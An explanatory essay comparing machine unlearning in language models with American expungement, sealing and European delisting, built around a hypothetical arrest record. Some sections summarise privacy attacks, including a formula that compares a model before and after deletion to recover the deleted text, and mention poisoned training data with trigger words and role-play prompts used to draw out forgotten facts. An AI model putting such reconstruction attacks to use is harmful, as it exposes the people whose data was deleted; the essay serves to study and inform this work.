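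*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) proposes protecting the data instead of the training process. The developer makes an anonymised version of the dataset, trains a base model on it, and then trains that model further on the original data to recover accuracy. When someone asks for deletion, the developer goes back to the base model and repeats only the further training, without that person's records. Any remaining trace can come only from the anonymised version. The experiments used tables and images, where it is fairly clear which fields to disguise. Forty news reports and forum threads about one woman would be much harder to anonymise.

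### What a deletion exposes

So far the observer has seen one model. In practice, a developer that honours a deletion request releases one model before the deletion and another after it, and comparing the two can reveal what was deleted. If a company publishes the total of its employees' salaries, then publishes it again without Alice's, anyone can subtract the second total from the first to find her salary. Recalculating the total perfectly does not protect her, because the subtraction relies on the second total being accurate.

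*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) was the first study to show that unlearning in machine learning models can reveal whose data the developer deleted. Its attack compared the outputs of the original and unlearned models, and in many cases this was more effective than attacking the original model alone.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extended the attack to language models and recovered the deleted text itself. Suppose the old model completes "Police arrested Joan Pruitt for" with "theft" 40 percent of the time and "shoplifting" 30 percent. The new model gives "theft" 50 percent and "shoplifting" 2 percent. Someone with only the old model would guess "theft". The attack exaggerates the difference between the models, scoring each word by

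log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

where w is greater than 1. With w = 2, "shoplifting" gets by far the higher score, because its probability collapsed when the page was removed.

On one benchmark, a small language model reproduced 10.1 percent of the deleted passages exactly before unlearning and 0.4 percent afterwards. An attacker using both versions recovered 22.4 percent. For a larger model, the attack raised the share recovered from 38.4 to 43.8 percent. These conditions favoured the attacker, because Wu and colleagues supplied the first half of each passage and removed the data only from a later stage of training. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one.

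Certificates can miss other clues. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers only the released models. If outsiders can see how long an update took or whether it failed, the developer needs a separate analysis.

A deletion can also expose people who never asked for one. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that lets people test a model before it publishes the weights. Bob finds that the model does not repeat his personal information, so he makes no request. The company then unlearns other people's data and publishes a model that does repeat Bob's information, when it is too late for him to object.

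Some experimental evidence suggests that after a deletion, the people whose data remains become easier to identify. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) used membership inference, a statistical test of whether an example was in the training data. On a set of small photographs, the test correctly recognised 80.27 percent of the retained pictures before a deletion and 90.87 percent afterwards, even though they had retrained the model from scratch. These figures count only correct identifications, so part of the rise could come from the test labelling more pictures as training data, whether or not they were.

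### Protecting the undeleted

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem lies in the definitions. Suppose a company has five salaries of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and publishes the median, $50,000. Alice, who earns $70,000, asks the company to delete her data. With four salaries left, the company publishes the lower of the two middle values, $40,000. The recalculation is correct, but it reveals the salary of someone who did not ask for deletion.

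The median example may seem unfair, because an exact median reveals one person's salary even without deletions. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a developer can carry out once with strong privacy for everyone. The dataset contains people's records and some blank entries that belong to the attacker. The number of blanks determines which small batch of statistical questions about the other people the developer has to answer. One batch of approximate answers reveals little about anyone. But the attacker deletes the blanks one at a time, and after each deletion the developer retrains perfectly and answers a new batch. The attacker eventually has enough answers to reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The attack can require far fewer blanks than the number of people it exposes.

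The task is contrived, but it shows that a developer can satisfy the definition of exact unlearning while leaking nearly everyone's data. Certified unlearning has the same flaw, because perfect retraining satisfies its definition at any ε. The task does not show that deletions from a chatbot would leak this much.

Cohen and colleagues propose a new definition, "undeleted-safe", which requires that someone who knows only the first release and the deleted records could simulate all the later releases. The later releases then reveal nothing new about the people who remain. A published total passes, because anyone who knows Alice's salary can subtract it from the total, but the exact median fails. The older method of computing a model from counts can also pass if the developer adds noise to the counts only once, at the start, and then subtracts the deleted records.

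The definition leaves Alice unprotected by design, because Cohen and colleagues think she should be free to accept the risk. It also does not require the developer to delete anything. A company that published one median and ignored every request would satisfy it, so it can only supplement a definition of forgetting.

In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) restore the missing requirement. If two datasets have different histories but contain the same records from some date onward, the releases from that date on must have the same probability distribution. This requirement, which they call retroactivity, is close to what exact unlearning was meant to achieve. Separately, they require differential privacy for the sequence of releases as a whole, which protects both Alice and the people who remain.

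Kaplan and colleagues prove that private algorithms for totals, counts by category and some methods of clustering can be made retroactive with essentially no further loss of accuracy. But when counting the distinct values in a changing dataset, existing private algorithms achieve small errors on easy data by tracking how often values have appeared and disappeared. A retroactive algorithm's answers cannot depend on deleted history, so its errors must be much larger, even on data from which nobody has ever deleted anything.

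None of these results covers a large language model. They also require the developer to add noise from the first release onward, so they don't help Joan if the company has already published a model trained on her 40 pages without adding noise.

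## Forgetting as a change in what the model says and does

According to Bogen and colleagues, most of the methods that researchers call unlearning in generative AI only try to make unwanted answers less likely. They provide neither a proof nor a retrained model, so the result can count as forgetting only under the behavioural definition. A tester might ask 500 questions about Joan Pruitt, and if no answer mentions the arrest, the model has forgotten it by that definition. The tester needs no access to the training data. But the tests are part of the definition, so whether the model has forgotten the arrest may depend on which questions the tester asks.

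### Five ways to change the answers

Yoon and colleagues sort the methods into five families, of which all but output filtering change the weights.

One family lowers the probability of the target text. Its simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Normal training subtracts the gradient to make a text more probable, so the developer adds it instead:

θ_new = θ + η∇L(θ; F)

Each step makes the pages in the forget set F less probable, but it also changes weights that the model needs for other answers. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried a related method on a model that had learned about invented authors. After two rounds, its answer to a question about one author's career began "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". Developers therefore usually train the model at the same time on data it should keep, called the retain set.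 Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also limits the damage, because its updates get smaller as the target text becomes less probable than it was under the original model.

Another family of methods disrupts the model's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that pushes these numbers away from their original values when the model processes hazardous text and keeps them close to those values on harmless text. The model's answers on the hazardous topic then become unreliable.

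Editing replaces one fact with another. A developer could train the model to state that Joan has never been arrested, which is roughly how an expungement order treats her. Refusal training teaches the model to say that it doesn't know. To do this, Maini and colleagues used 100 wordings of "I do not know the answer".

For output filtering, the developer can screen questions and answers, add hidden instructions to the prompt, or restrict which words the system may produce.

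| Method | Possible answer to "Why did police arrest Joan Pruitt?" | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering probability | A wrong guess, or broken text | Yes |
| Scrambling representations | Nonsense | Yes |
| Editing facts | "She has never been arrested." | Yes |
| Training refusals | "I don't know." | Yes |
| Filtering outputs | A stock message from the filter | No |

*The answers are invented.*

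Changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily remove the information they hold about a person. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about Joan has to distinguish them from questions about other people, so its weights must still hold some information about her.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare these methods on shared sets of tests called benchmarks. Of four leading benchmarks, TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, MUSE does so for one of its scores, and RWKU and WMDP do not.

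TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

with the probabilities adjusted for the length of the answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and the wrong ones 3 percent on average, the ratio is 0.05. If it had never learned the fact, all the answers might get about 5 percent, for a ratio near 1. TOFU then compares the ratios with those of a model trained only on the remaining authors. The comparison produces a p-value, the probability that chance alone would make two equivalent models differ this much. A high p-value counts as good forgetting.

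None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested reached a p-value of 0.05 when the model had to forget 2 authors. Some methods reached it when there were more authors to forget, but only after the models had become unusable.

A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. Two authors provide 40 questions, while 20 authors provide 400, which is enough to detect much smaller differences. TOFU is also an easy case, because everything the model knows about an author comes from 20 known questions and answers, whereas Joan would first have to find 40 web pages.

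*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of its criteria protect the data's owner: the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. Three more serve the developer, who needs the model to stay useful and to handle both large and repeated deletions. The scores for reproducing text and answering questions measure overlap with the original, and a lower score is always better.

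Only the score for revealing the training data uses a retrained model. It measures how well membership inference can tell the forget set from similar text that the model never saw, and compares this with the result for the retrained model. A developer can fail this test by suppressing too much, because if the model gives Joan's pages a far lower probability than it gives ordinary unseen news stories, an observer can tell that someone targeted them. Of the eight methods Lee and colleagues tested, only one avoided severe leakage.

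*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a request to forget "everything about Joan Pruitt". It gives the developer the name of a famous person, such as Stephen King, and no forget set. It has 13,131 test items about 200 such people, including ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and adversarial prompts that use tricks such as role play. Another 11,379 items check whether the model still knows related facts. After unlearning, the fill-in-the-blank and adversarial items drew out more about the person than ordinary questions did. But Jin and colleagues chose people whom many models know well, so their results may not apply to someone like Joan.

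WMDP, as first published, had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what someone would need for a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Random guessing should score about 25 percent, but a model can do much better without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. Li and colleagues point out that a high score also doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

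### Whether to call it unlearning

A model retrained without the forgotten text would still score above zero for reproducing it, presumably because any fluent continuation shares some words with the real one, so a score of zero isn't necessarily ideal. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports scores for the Harry Potter books in MUSE of 99.7 for the original model, 14.45 for a retrained model, and 0.90 for a model treated with the paper's own method. MUSE's rule treats 0.90 as better than 14.45, even though it means the method reduced reproduction of the text further than retraining did.

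For this reason, Yoon and colleagues argue that most work on language models should not be called unlearning. They add that several later papers used TOFU's questions without its retrained model and counted wrong answers as success. A method designed to block answers will do well on such a test even if it removes nothing from the model.

Yoon and colleagues' most persuasive example is poisoned data, which an attacker plants in a training set to make the model misbehave later, for example whenever a trigger word appears. Stopping the model from reciting the poisoned examples achieves nothing, because the harm is the misbehaviour they cause. In experiments they cite, existing methods often failed to remove the misbehaviour, even though the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples.

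Yoon and colleagues accept several of the objections to their view. They agree that keeping information out of answers is often enough when outputs are the only concern. Where retraining costs too much, they would accept a stand-in for the retrained model, such as the last version saved before the disputed data entered training, as long as the developer discloses this. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use came with a qualifier and a stated guarantee. Qualifying the term seems more realistic than asking a whole field to rename its work. A court could also see from the qualifier and guarantee what the developer compared the model with, which it needs to know.

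### Forgotten answers that came back

The practical objection to the behavioural definition is that a model can pass the tests and later reveal the information, even though no one has put it back.

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied unlearning methods to models trained on the MUSE texts and then compressed the models to 4 bits per weight. When the unlearning method was designed to keep the model useful, the model retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge it was meant to forget, and compression raised that to 83 percent. With one method, the figure for the Harry Potter books rose from 13 to about 89 percent.

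The cause is rounding. Compression to N bits rounds each weight to a multiple of

step = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. At 4 bits, the rounding step is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.318, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers. When most weights round to the same value before and after unlearning, the compressed unlearned model is almost the same as the compressed original.

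Unlearning methods make small changes to a model to keep it useful. Larger changes would survive the rounding but do more damage. Zhang and colleagues note that in MUSE, gradient ascent without a retain set destroyed nearly all of the model's usefulness, compared with 18 percent when the developer protected it.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation, and newer methods have reduced the problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that its method consistently reduced recovery under two kinds of 4-bit compression. With the method from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, the score for answering questions about the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after compression but stayed below the compressed retrained model's 35.4. The problem therefore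 looks solvable, but a developer that tests only the full model and then serves a compressed one to the public could miss knowledge that compression restores.

Further training is harder to withstand. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained models again on the TOFU authors they had unlearned. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly recovered the knowledge. The paper's own method resisted better, though not as well as retraining. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on one TOFU test that combined forgetting with the quality of other answers, while the next best method scored 0.83. Its forgetting also weakened after a single training pass through the forget set.

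Any model can be taught new facts, so relearning alone doesn't prove that a trace remained. But if an unlearned model picks up the facts faster than a retrained model does, it probably still held part of them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because unlearning mainly alters the dominant components of the model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. When the paper's method changed the minor components instead, less knowledge came back.

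The additional training may have nothing to do with the forgotten material. Companies routinely adapt models to their own documents, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how such harmless training can bring forgotten content back. It identifies sentence structure as a hidden driver. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested several methods this way and found that only its own, when run for longer than usual, withstood the extra training. After that training, the model answered 3 percent of questions about the forgotten material correctly. In a harder test, accuracy was 5 percent after 200 steps of further training and 15 percent after 1,000. Suppression can evidently be made much more durable, although these results come from the method's own designers.

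The evidence on rewording is mixed. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated TOFU into four other languages and made a Llama 3 model forget some of its fictional authors in English. The model passed TOFU's test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Bilingual reviewers had approved more than 93 percent of the sampled translations in every version, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the failure. Lizzo and Heck found that the model stores facts partly in a form shared across languages and partly in forms specific to each, and that removing the shared part caused forgetting across languages.

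A model fails TOFU's test when its probabilities differ detectably from a retrained model's. It could fail and still not answer a question correctly in Hindi, so Lizzo and Heck go somewhat beyond this result when they conclude that the information remains accessible. They also acknowledge that they tested only one unlearning method, and only on fictional facts.

In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), rewording the questions changed scores on the forgotten facts by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points and rarely recovered anything. Forcing the model to answer in a different language from the question made it reveal less. Simple rewording may therefore be a weaker threat than RWKU's results suggested, at least for newer methods. Compression and further training are more worrying because they change the model itself.

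### Filtering the data beforehand

If suppression can wear off, an alternative is never to train the model on the material. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a leading method for scrambling internal representations, to the unfiltered model.

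Circuit breaking and filtering at first looked similar on the usual behavioural tests, and a regulator would have had little reason to prefer either. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, while filtering did slightly better when the model couldn't see the answer options.

The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of training on hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training methods could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles made circuit breaking ineffective but did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

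Filtering failed when the answer was supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand the biology in the abstracts. Models with circuit breaking did not answer well, even with the abstracts. Using both methods together gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

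O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, a large-scale form of fact editing. This didn't suppress the real knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models better at guessing.

The filtered models are close to a retraining baseline, although the filter was much broader than a forget set and discarded harmless documents along with hazardous ones. Biology facts may also be easier to keep out of a model than hacking skill, since Kimi K3.1 Pro gained most of that skill without the cyberattack material. But the experiment shows that two models can pass nearly the same tests when one never learned the information and the other learned it but doesn't produce it.

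### Removal and suppression as separate goals

The behavioural definition still has some value. Joan loses a job because an employer reads an answer, and a trace in the weights that never affects an answer does her no harm. Bogen and colleagues, who are sceptical of unlearning in general, think that in many cases the interested parties mainly care about suppressing outputs. Suppression can also cover sources Joan doesn't know about. A filter that blocks any mention of her arrest works whether the model learned of it from the local paper or from a forum thread missing from her list.

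Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different goals and that neither can replace the other. Removing data doesn't guarantee safe outputs. Their clearest example of this is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data therefore included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, though it did include people's own photographs, some perhaps from Disney World. The model still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one.

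The same can happen with personal information. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers may generate a particular person's number even if the developer removed every page containing it from the training data. Or a user may type in what is publicly known about someone, and the model may correctly infer an illness from what it learned about similar people. Retraining without that person's data would not prevent either outcome.

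Suppression does nothing for a person who objects that the company used her data without permission, because the model still benefits from the data even if it never mentions her. Bogen and colleagues suggest that removing the data might be enough in her case, even if the model could still infer things about her from data that the company had a right to use. A filter would probably not satisfy a law that requires the removal of particular training data, but it might satisfy a law meant to prevent disclosure if it worked well enough.

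No test can cover every question someone might ask, so it is hard to settle how well a model must forget. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to consider whether the developer made reasonable efforts, and not to punish every answer that still reveals the information. In Joan's case, reasonable efforts might mean keeping her 40 pages out of the next training run, blocking answers about the arrest in the current system, and repeating the tests whenever the developer compresses the model or trains it further. If the developer has published the weights, it can't repeat the tests on copies that other people have changed.

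## How expungement and sealing erase a record in law

American states had to choose between removing information and restricting its use long before AI developers did. The judge who expunged Joan Pruitt's arrest may have told officials to destroy the file, restrict access to it, or answer questions as if it did not exist, since "expunge" can mean any of these.

### From arrest to order

An arrest creates several records. In Joan's case, the police had a report, her fingerprints and a photograph, the prosecutor had a file, and the court had a docket. State and national databases would usually have an entry too. Much of this is public from the first day. Lageson and Corda note in *Chasing a Clean Slate* (2024) that police blotters, the logs of police activity, have long been public, and that Americans have a common-law right to inspect and copy court records.

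To clear the record, Joan must first be eligible, which depends on the offence, how the case ended and often how long ago it was. A 2023 count by Corda, quoted in Lageson and Corda, groups states by the type of record they will clear, not by the remedy they use. All 50 states and Washington, D.C. offer some form of relief for most cases that ended without a conviction, as Joan's did. Convictions are harder to clear, though 46 states and D.C. offer relief for many misdemeanours, the less serious crimes, and 43 states do so for at least some felonies. Only 14 states offer broad relief for both. Another 23 offer limited relief, and six cover felonies only if the person has been pardoned. Four states and the federal government have no general procedure for clearing convictions.

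The traditional route is a petition to a court, which *Understanding the Intent and Impact* (Hustedt, Bechtel and Lattimore, 2025) describes as typically burdensome and often costly. In New Jersey, as Justice Albin of the state's Supreme Court explained in *G.D. v. Kenny* (2011), a person with a first conviction had to wait ten years from the conviction, the payment of the fine, or the end of prison, probation or parole, whichever came last. If the judge granted the petition, the order applied to the government agencies that had received notice of it.

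G.D., whom the court identified only by his initials, was sentenced in 1993 to five years in prison for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute it. In June 2006 a judge granted his expungement petition. The order required the police and court agencies it named to release nothing about the case and to reply, with some exceptions, that there was no record. The state's Department of Corrections still listed his conviction on its website in August 2008.

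### Destroyed, closed or relabelled

Lageson and Corda note that statutes sometimes confuse expungement with sealing. The standard American law dictionary, which Rips quotes in *Off the Record*, defines expungement as covering both "destruction and sealing". Rips also found that in many states with juvenile expungement laws, officials never destroy any records.

In New Jersey, for example, expunging an adult's record effectively seals it. An agency that receives an expungement order takes the file out of its ordinary records and puts it under the control of one designated person.

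Connecticut's law is harder to classify. In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), Judge Wesley describes the state's Erasure Statute as requiring officials to destroy arrest records if the case ends in a dismissal, an acquittal or a pardon, or if prosecutors drop it. Yet the statute allows a court to disclose "erased" records to someone who sues over a false arrest, which is possible only if a copy still exists. It also exempts court reporters' transcripts, and Connecticut's courts have held that it doesn't cover fingerprints, photographs or physical descriptions.

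A set-aside cancels the conviction itself, but the case often stays visible, with a note that the court has set the conviction aside. Here too, the name doesn't reliably indicate the effect. Michigan's statute, for example, uses "set aside" for a remedy that also closes the record to the public.

Rips points out that a state that actually destroys juvenile records also loses the statistics in them, and may no longer be able to work out how many of the children its police arrested were Black, or how many were arrested again. She proposes destroying the link between the child and the record and keeping the rest in a form that doesn't identify anyone. A similar approach would suit many requests to AI developers. In Joan's case, the developer would remove what the model memorised about her and keep what it learned from her pages about crime reports in general. The retraining baseline is stricter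 because it removes both.

### An arrest "deemed" never to have happened

An expungement order works mostly through a legal fiction, a rule that officials must treat something as true for certain purposes even though they know it is false. Under Connecticut's statute, a person whose record the state has erased is "deemed to have never been arrested" and may say so under oath.

According to Wesley, prosecutors can't rely on the erased records at a later trial, and a judge can't give a longer sentence for a later crime because of the arrest. If the state decides to pursue the original case again, it has to file new charges as if the first ones had never existed. A witness may still tell a jury what the person did, because the fiction covers the arrest and the prosecution but not the underlying events.

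New Jersey's exceptions show how selective such a rule can be.

| Who | Position after an expungement |
|---|---|
| The person | May usually deny the conviction, but must disclose it when applying for work with the courts, police or prisons |
| Agencies under the order | Must isolate the file and generally reply that there is no record |
| Judges setting bail or a sentence, and parole boards | May use the record |
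| Parties to a lawsuit about the record | May inspect it if a court finds a compelling need |
| The state's real estate commission | May keep what it has on file |
| Newspapers and neighbours | Not covered |

*New Jersey law as Albin described it in 2011.*

The entry on the real estate commission comes from a 1986 case. An estate agent had lost his licence because of a conviction and then regained it. A court later expunged the conviction, and he wanted the commission to remove it from its files. A New Jersey appeals court refused because the statute named courts and law enforcement agencies, and the commission, as a licensing body, was neither.

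Immigration authorities use their own definition of a conviction. In *Matter of Roldan* (1999), the Board of Immigration Appeals held that a conviction generally still counts under federal immigration law after a state has expunged it as a reward for rehabilitation. A person could therefore follow a state form's instructions and truthfully answer "no" about an expunged conviction, yet still face deportation for it.

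### True reports of an erased arrest

Lorraine Martin's case was similar to Joan's. In August 2010 police in Connecticut searched her house, found marijuana, scales and plastic bags, and arrested her and her two sons. Local news outlets reported the arrest online. Prosecutors later dropped the case and the state erased her records, but the outlets refused to take the stories down. Martin sued for libel and related wrongs. She accepted that the articles had been true when they appeared but argued that the erasure had made them false.

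The federal appeals court rejected this. Wesley wrote that the statute creates legal fictions and cannot "undo historical facts". The statute is part of the state's rules of criminal procedure, and its exceptions concern only courts and law enforcement, so the court saw no sign that legislators meant to regulate anyone else.

Martin also argued, less ambitiously, that the articles misled readers by leaving out how the case ended. American law recognises defamation by omission. In an older Tennessee case, a newspaper reported that a woman had found her husband at another woman's home and shot at them both. It didn't mention that several neighbours were with them or that the shooting was accidental, so readers would have inferred an affair. The court thought the articles about Martin carried no such false implication, because reasonable readers know that police sometimes arrest innocent people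 and that prosecutors drop charges. That may give employers too much credit, since Wesley says earlier in the opinion that they may reject applicants over an arrest without checking whether a conviction followed.

G.D. had lost on similar grounds four years earlier. In 2007 a local party organisation mailed flyers attacking a candidate who had once employed him. One flyer called G.D. a drug dealer who went to jail for five years for selling cocaine near a public school. He argued that the expungement made the statement legally false. New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and Albin added that G.D. could not reasonably expect privacy in facts that had been public for so long before the expungement order.

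New Jersey had a law against revealing an arrest or conviction that the speaker knew a court had expunged. Read literally, it would have made the flyers a crime if their creators had known of the order. But Albin held that the law did not punish people for speaking truthfully about information they had lawfully obtained from public records, because punishing them would probably violate the right to free speech.

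The privacy group EPIC, in its brief for *G.D. v. Kenny*, had argued that expungement reflects a judge's finding about fairness, which courts should respect regardless of changes in technology or business practices. The objection has some weight, because an order that leaves every outside copy free to circulate gives people much less than its wording suggests. But courts in Massachusetts and Oregon had reached the same result as New Jersey's decades before the web made the copies easy to find. Goldman (2015), in *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can’t Be Erased From the Internet*, goes further than the Martin decision, which did not discuss the First Amendment. He argues that a state would "unquestionably" violate the amendment if it extended its erasure law to publishers.

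In 1960 New Jersey's governor, Robert Meyner, vetoed a bill to extend expungement to dismissed charges. He warned that a criminal complaint produces many other records, which would survive without the official record to support them, and asked how anyone would expunge newspaper accounts or people's memories.

On this reasoning, Joan's order doesn't require an AI developer to do anything, because the developer isn't a court or a police force and it copied reports that were true. Courts applying the defence of truth overlook minor inaccuracies, as they did with the flyer about G.D., but the defence wouldn't cover a chatbot that said Joan had been convicted when she had only been arrested. That statement would have been false even before the expungement.

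### Higher wages after expungement in Michigan

An order that binds only officials can still greatly help the person who receives it. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2019) used anonymised data from across Michigan to compare people who had received expungements with similar people who had not. Within a year, recipients' wages were on average more than 22 percent above their previous trend. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding jobs and from people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid jobs.

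Recipients also had very low rates of later crime, which compared favorably with the general population's. That answers the worry that expungement hides dangerous people from employers, but it doesn't prove that expungement reduces crime. Michigan required people to wait before applying and gave judges discretion over applications, so the recipients were a select group. Selection may also explain part of the wage gain, because someone about to look for work has a good reason to apply for expungement then.

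The main weakness was that few people benefited. Only 6.5 percent of those eligible to have their records removed from public view obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying.

The study also depended on Michigan having kept the records. If the state had destroyed them, nobody could have followed the recipients afterwards.

### Clean slate laws

Clean slate laws are meant to close this gap by requiring the state to find eligible records and clear them without a petition. Lageson and Corda think privacy has become an important, if seldom mentioned, reason for these laws' success. Politicians who would hesitate to support forgiving offenders can treat a criminal record as another kind of personal data that needs protection.

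Chen, Lageson and Adams (2026), in *Algorithmic Justice*, count 27 states with at least one automatic provision. Thirteen of them, along with Washington, D.C., have laws broad enough to meet the Clean Slate Initiative's criteria for a clean slate law. According to the group's *State of Clean Slate March 2026*, supporters were still competing at the end of March to produce a 14th, and Maine's bill was waiting for votes in both chambers. The group's *States of Clean Slate End of Year Wrap Up* (2025) put the number of people "on a path to" full or partial sealing at more than 18 million. This is the number of people the laws should help, not the number of records cleared. The group's strategic plan, announced on December 3, 2026, aims for 24 million eligible people by 2031.

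Most clean slate laws leave out serious offences. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* lists sex crimes, felony domestic violence, human trafficking, child abuse and terrorism among the usual exclusions. People whose records don't qualify must petition instead.

Each exclusion also makes the work harder, because a computer has to apply it to old and incomplete data. Hustedt and colleagues say that eligibility rules have delayed the laws for this reason. A program may not be able to identify the offence from a clerk's free-text note, and it can't determine whether a case qualifies if nobody entered the outcome. In Pennsylvania, some counties had to go back to paper files to find out.

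Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish "automatic" clearance, which the state starts, from "automated" clearance, which software carries out. Officials they interviewed in Utah described a process that is automatic but only partly automated. The courts send prosecutors a list of eligible cases, the prosecutors have a set time to review it, and a judge signs the orders. The orders then go to the state's Bureau of Criminal Identification in a weekly batch, where software tries to match each one to a person and an incident. According to a law enforcement official, it succeeds for only 14 or 15 percent. For the rest, staff have to search by hand, and they check the FBI's record as well. Finally, the bureau notifies the local police, whom a court official described as swamped. They have their own copy to clear, often without software for the job.

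Utah can build a clean slate programme more easily than most states because all its courts share one computer system. Pennsylvania had three systems and, according to a Utah official, had to build its programme three times. In Oklahoma, a legal aid provider said the state was still working on a plan as its three-year deadline approached. Connecticut had to bring back retired programmers who understood its old software. Accurate's *Clean Slate Laws* (2026), an update from a background screening company, still reported delays there in the middle of the year.

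So even the state, which created these records and gave them case numbers, has trouble finding every entry about one person. An AI developer looking for Joan's 40 pages in a scraped dataset has no case numbers to search by.

Automatic clearance may not raise wages as much as petitions did in Michigan. Chen and colleagues suggest that poor implementation and too little contact with the people the laws are meant to help may partly explain why the effects have been hard to see. Someone who doesn't know that the state has sealed her record may keep disclosing it, or may decide not to apply for a job at all.

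### Delisting from search results

European law has a remedy that leaves information where it is but makes it harder to find. Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. The court also held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper is entitled to keep the page online. A search that doesn't use the name can still lead to the page.

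The right isn't absolute. MLRC MediaLawLetter's *Dutch Court Rejects Right to Be Forgotten* (2014) describes how an Amsterdam court rejected a convicted man's request later that year. The court read the EU ruling as protecting people from being pursued for a long time by "excessive" or "unnecessarily defamatory" material. According to the article, the EU court hadn't mentioned long pursuit or unnecessary defamation. Joan would have a better claim than he did, because her charge was minor and prosecutors dropped it, but she lives in the United States, where Google doesn't have to grant such requests.

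### How the legal forms compare with the technical ones

Destroying a record is the legal counterpart of removing data from a model. Shredding Joan's file leaves the clerk with nothing from it, just as retraining without her 40 pages leaves the developer with nothing from them. Shredding is far easier, because the file is in one place and an inspector can see that the shelf is empty. But retraining goes further in one respect, because it rebuilds the model as if the pages had never been there, while shredding a file doesn't reverse decisions already based on it. Neither removes copies that other people hold, including those in private background databases.

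Sealing resembles access control, such as a filter around an unchanged model, and it works only if someone checks who is asking. A records clerk can give the file to a police officer and refuse a landlord, but a public chatbot usually can't tell the two apart. If the developer has published the weights, nobody checks who is using the model. Unlike a sealed file, which has no effect while it stays closed, suppressed training data continues to influence the model's other answers.

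The "deemed" fiction is a rule about behaviour. New Jersey tells an agency to reply that it has no record but lets it keep the file, much as refusal training teaches a model to say "I don't know". A behavioural test normally expects the same answer whoever asks, but under the fiction an employer and a sentencing judge get different answers. The fiction also gives Joan a permission that no one else has. An Oregon court wrote in 1981 that the state's expungement law let certain people misrepresent their own past without making what they said true. If a developer edits a model to state that Joan has never been arrested, the model tells a falsehood that only she has the right to tell. A model that said nothing about her arrest would be closer to what the law requires of officials.

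A set-aside is most like adding a correction, so that any output mentioning the arrest also mentions that prosecutors dropped the charge. Changing the weights may not do this reliably, since a model can learn one fact and miss the other.

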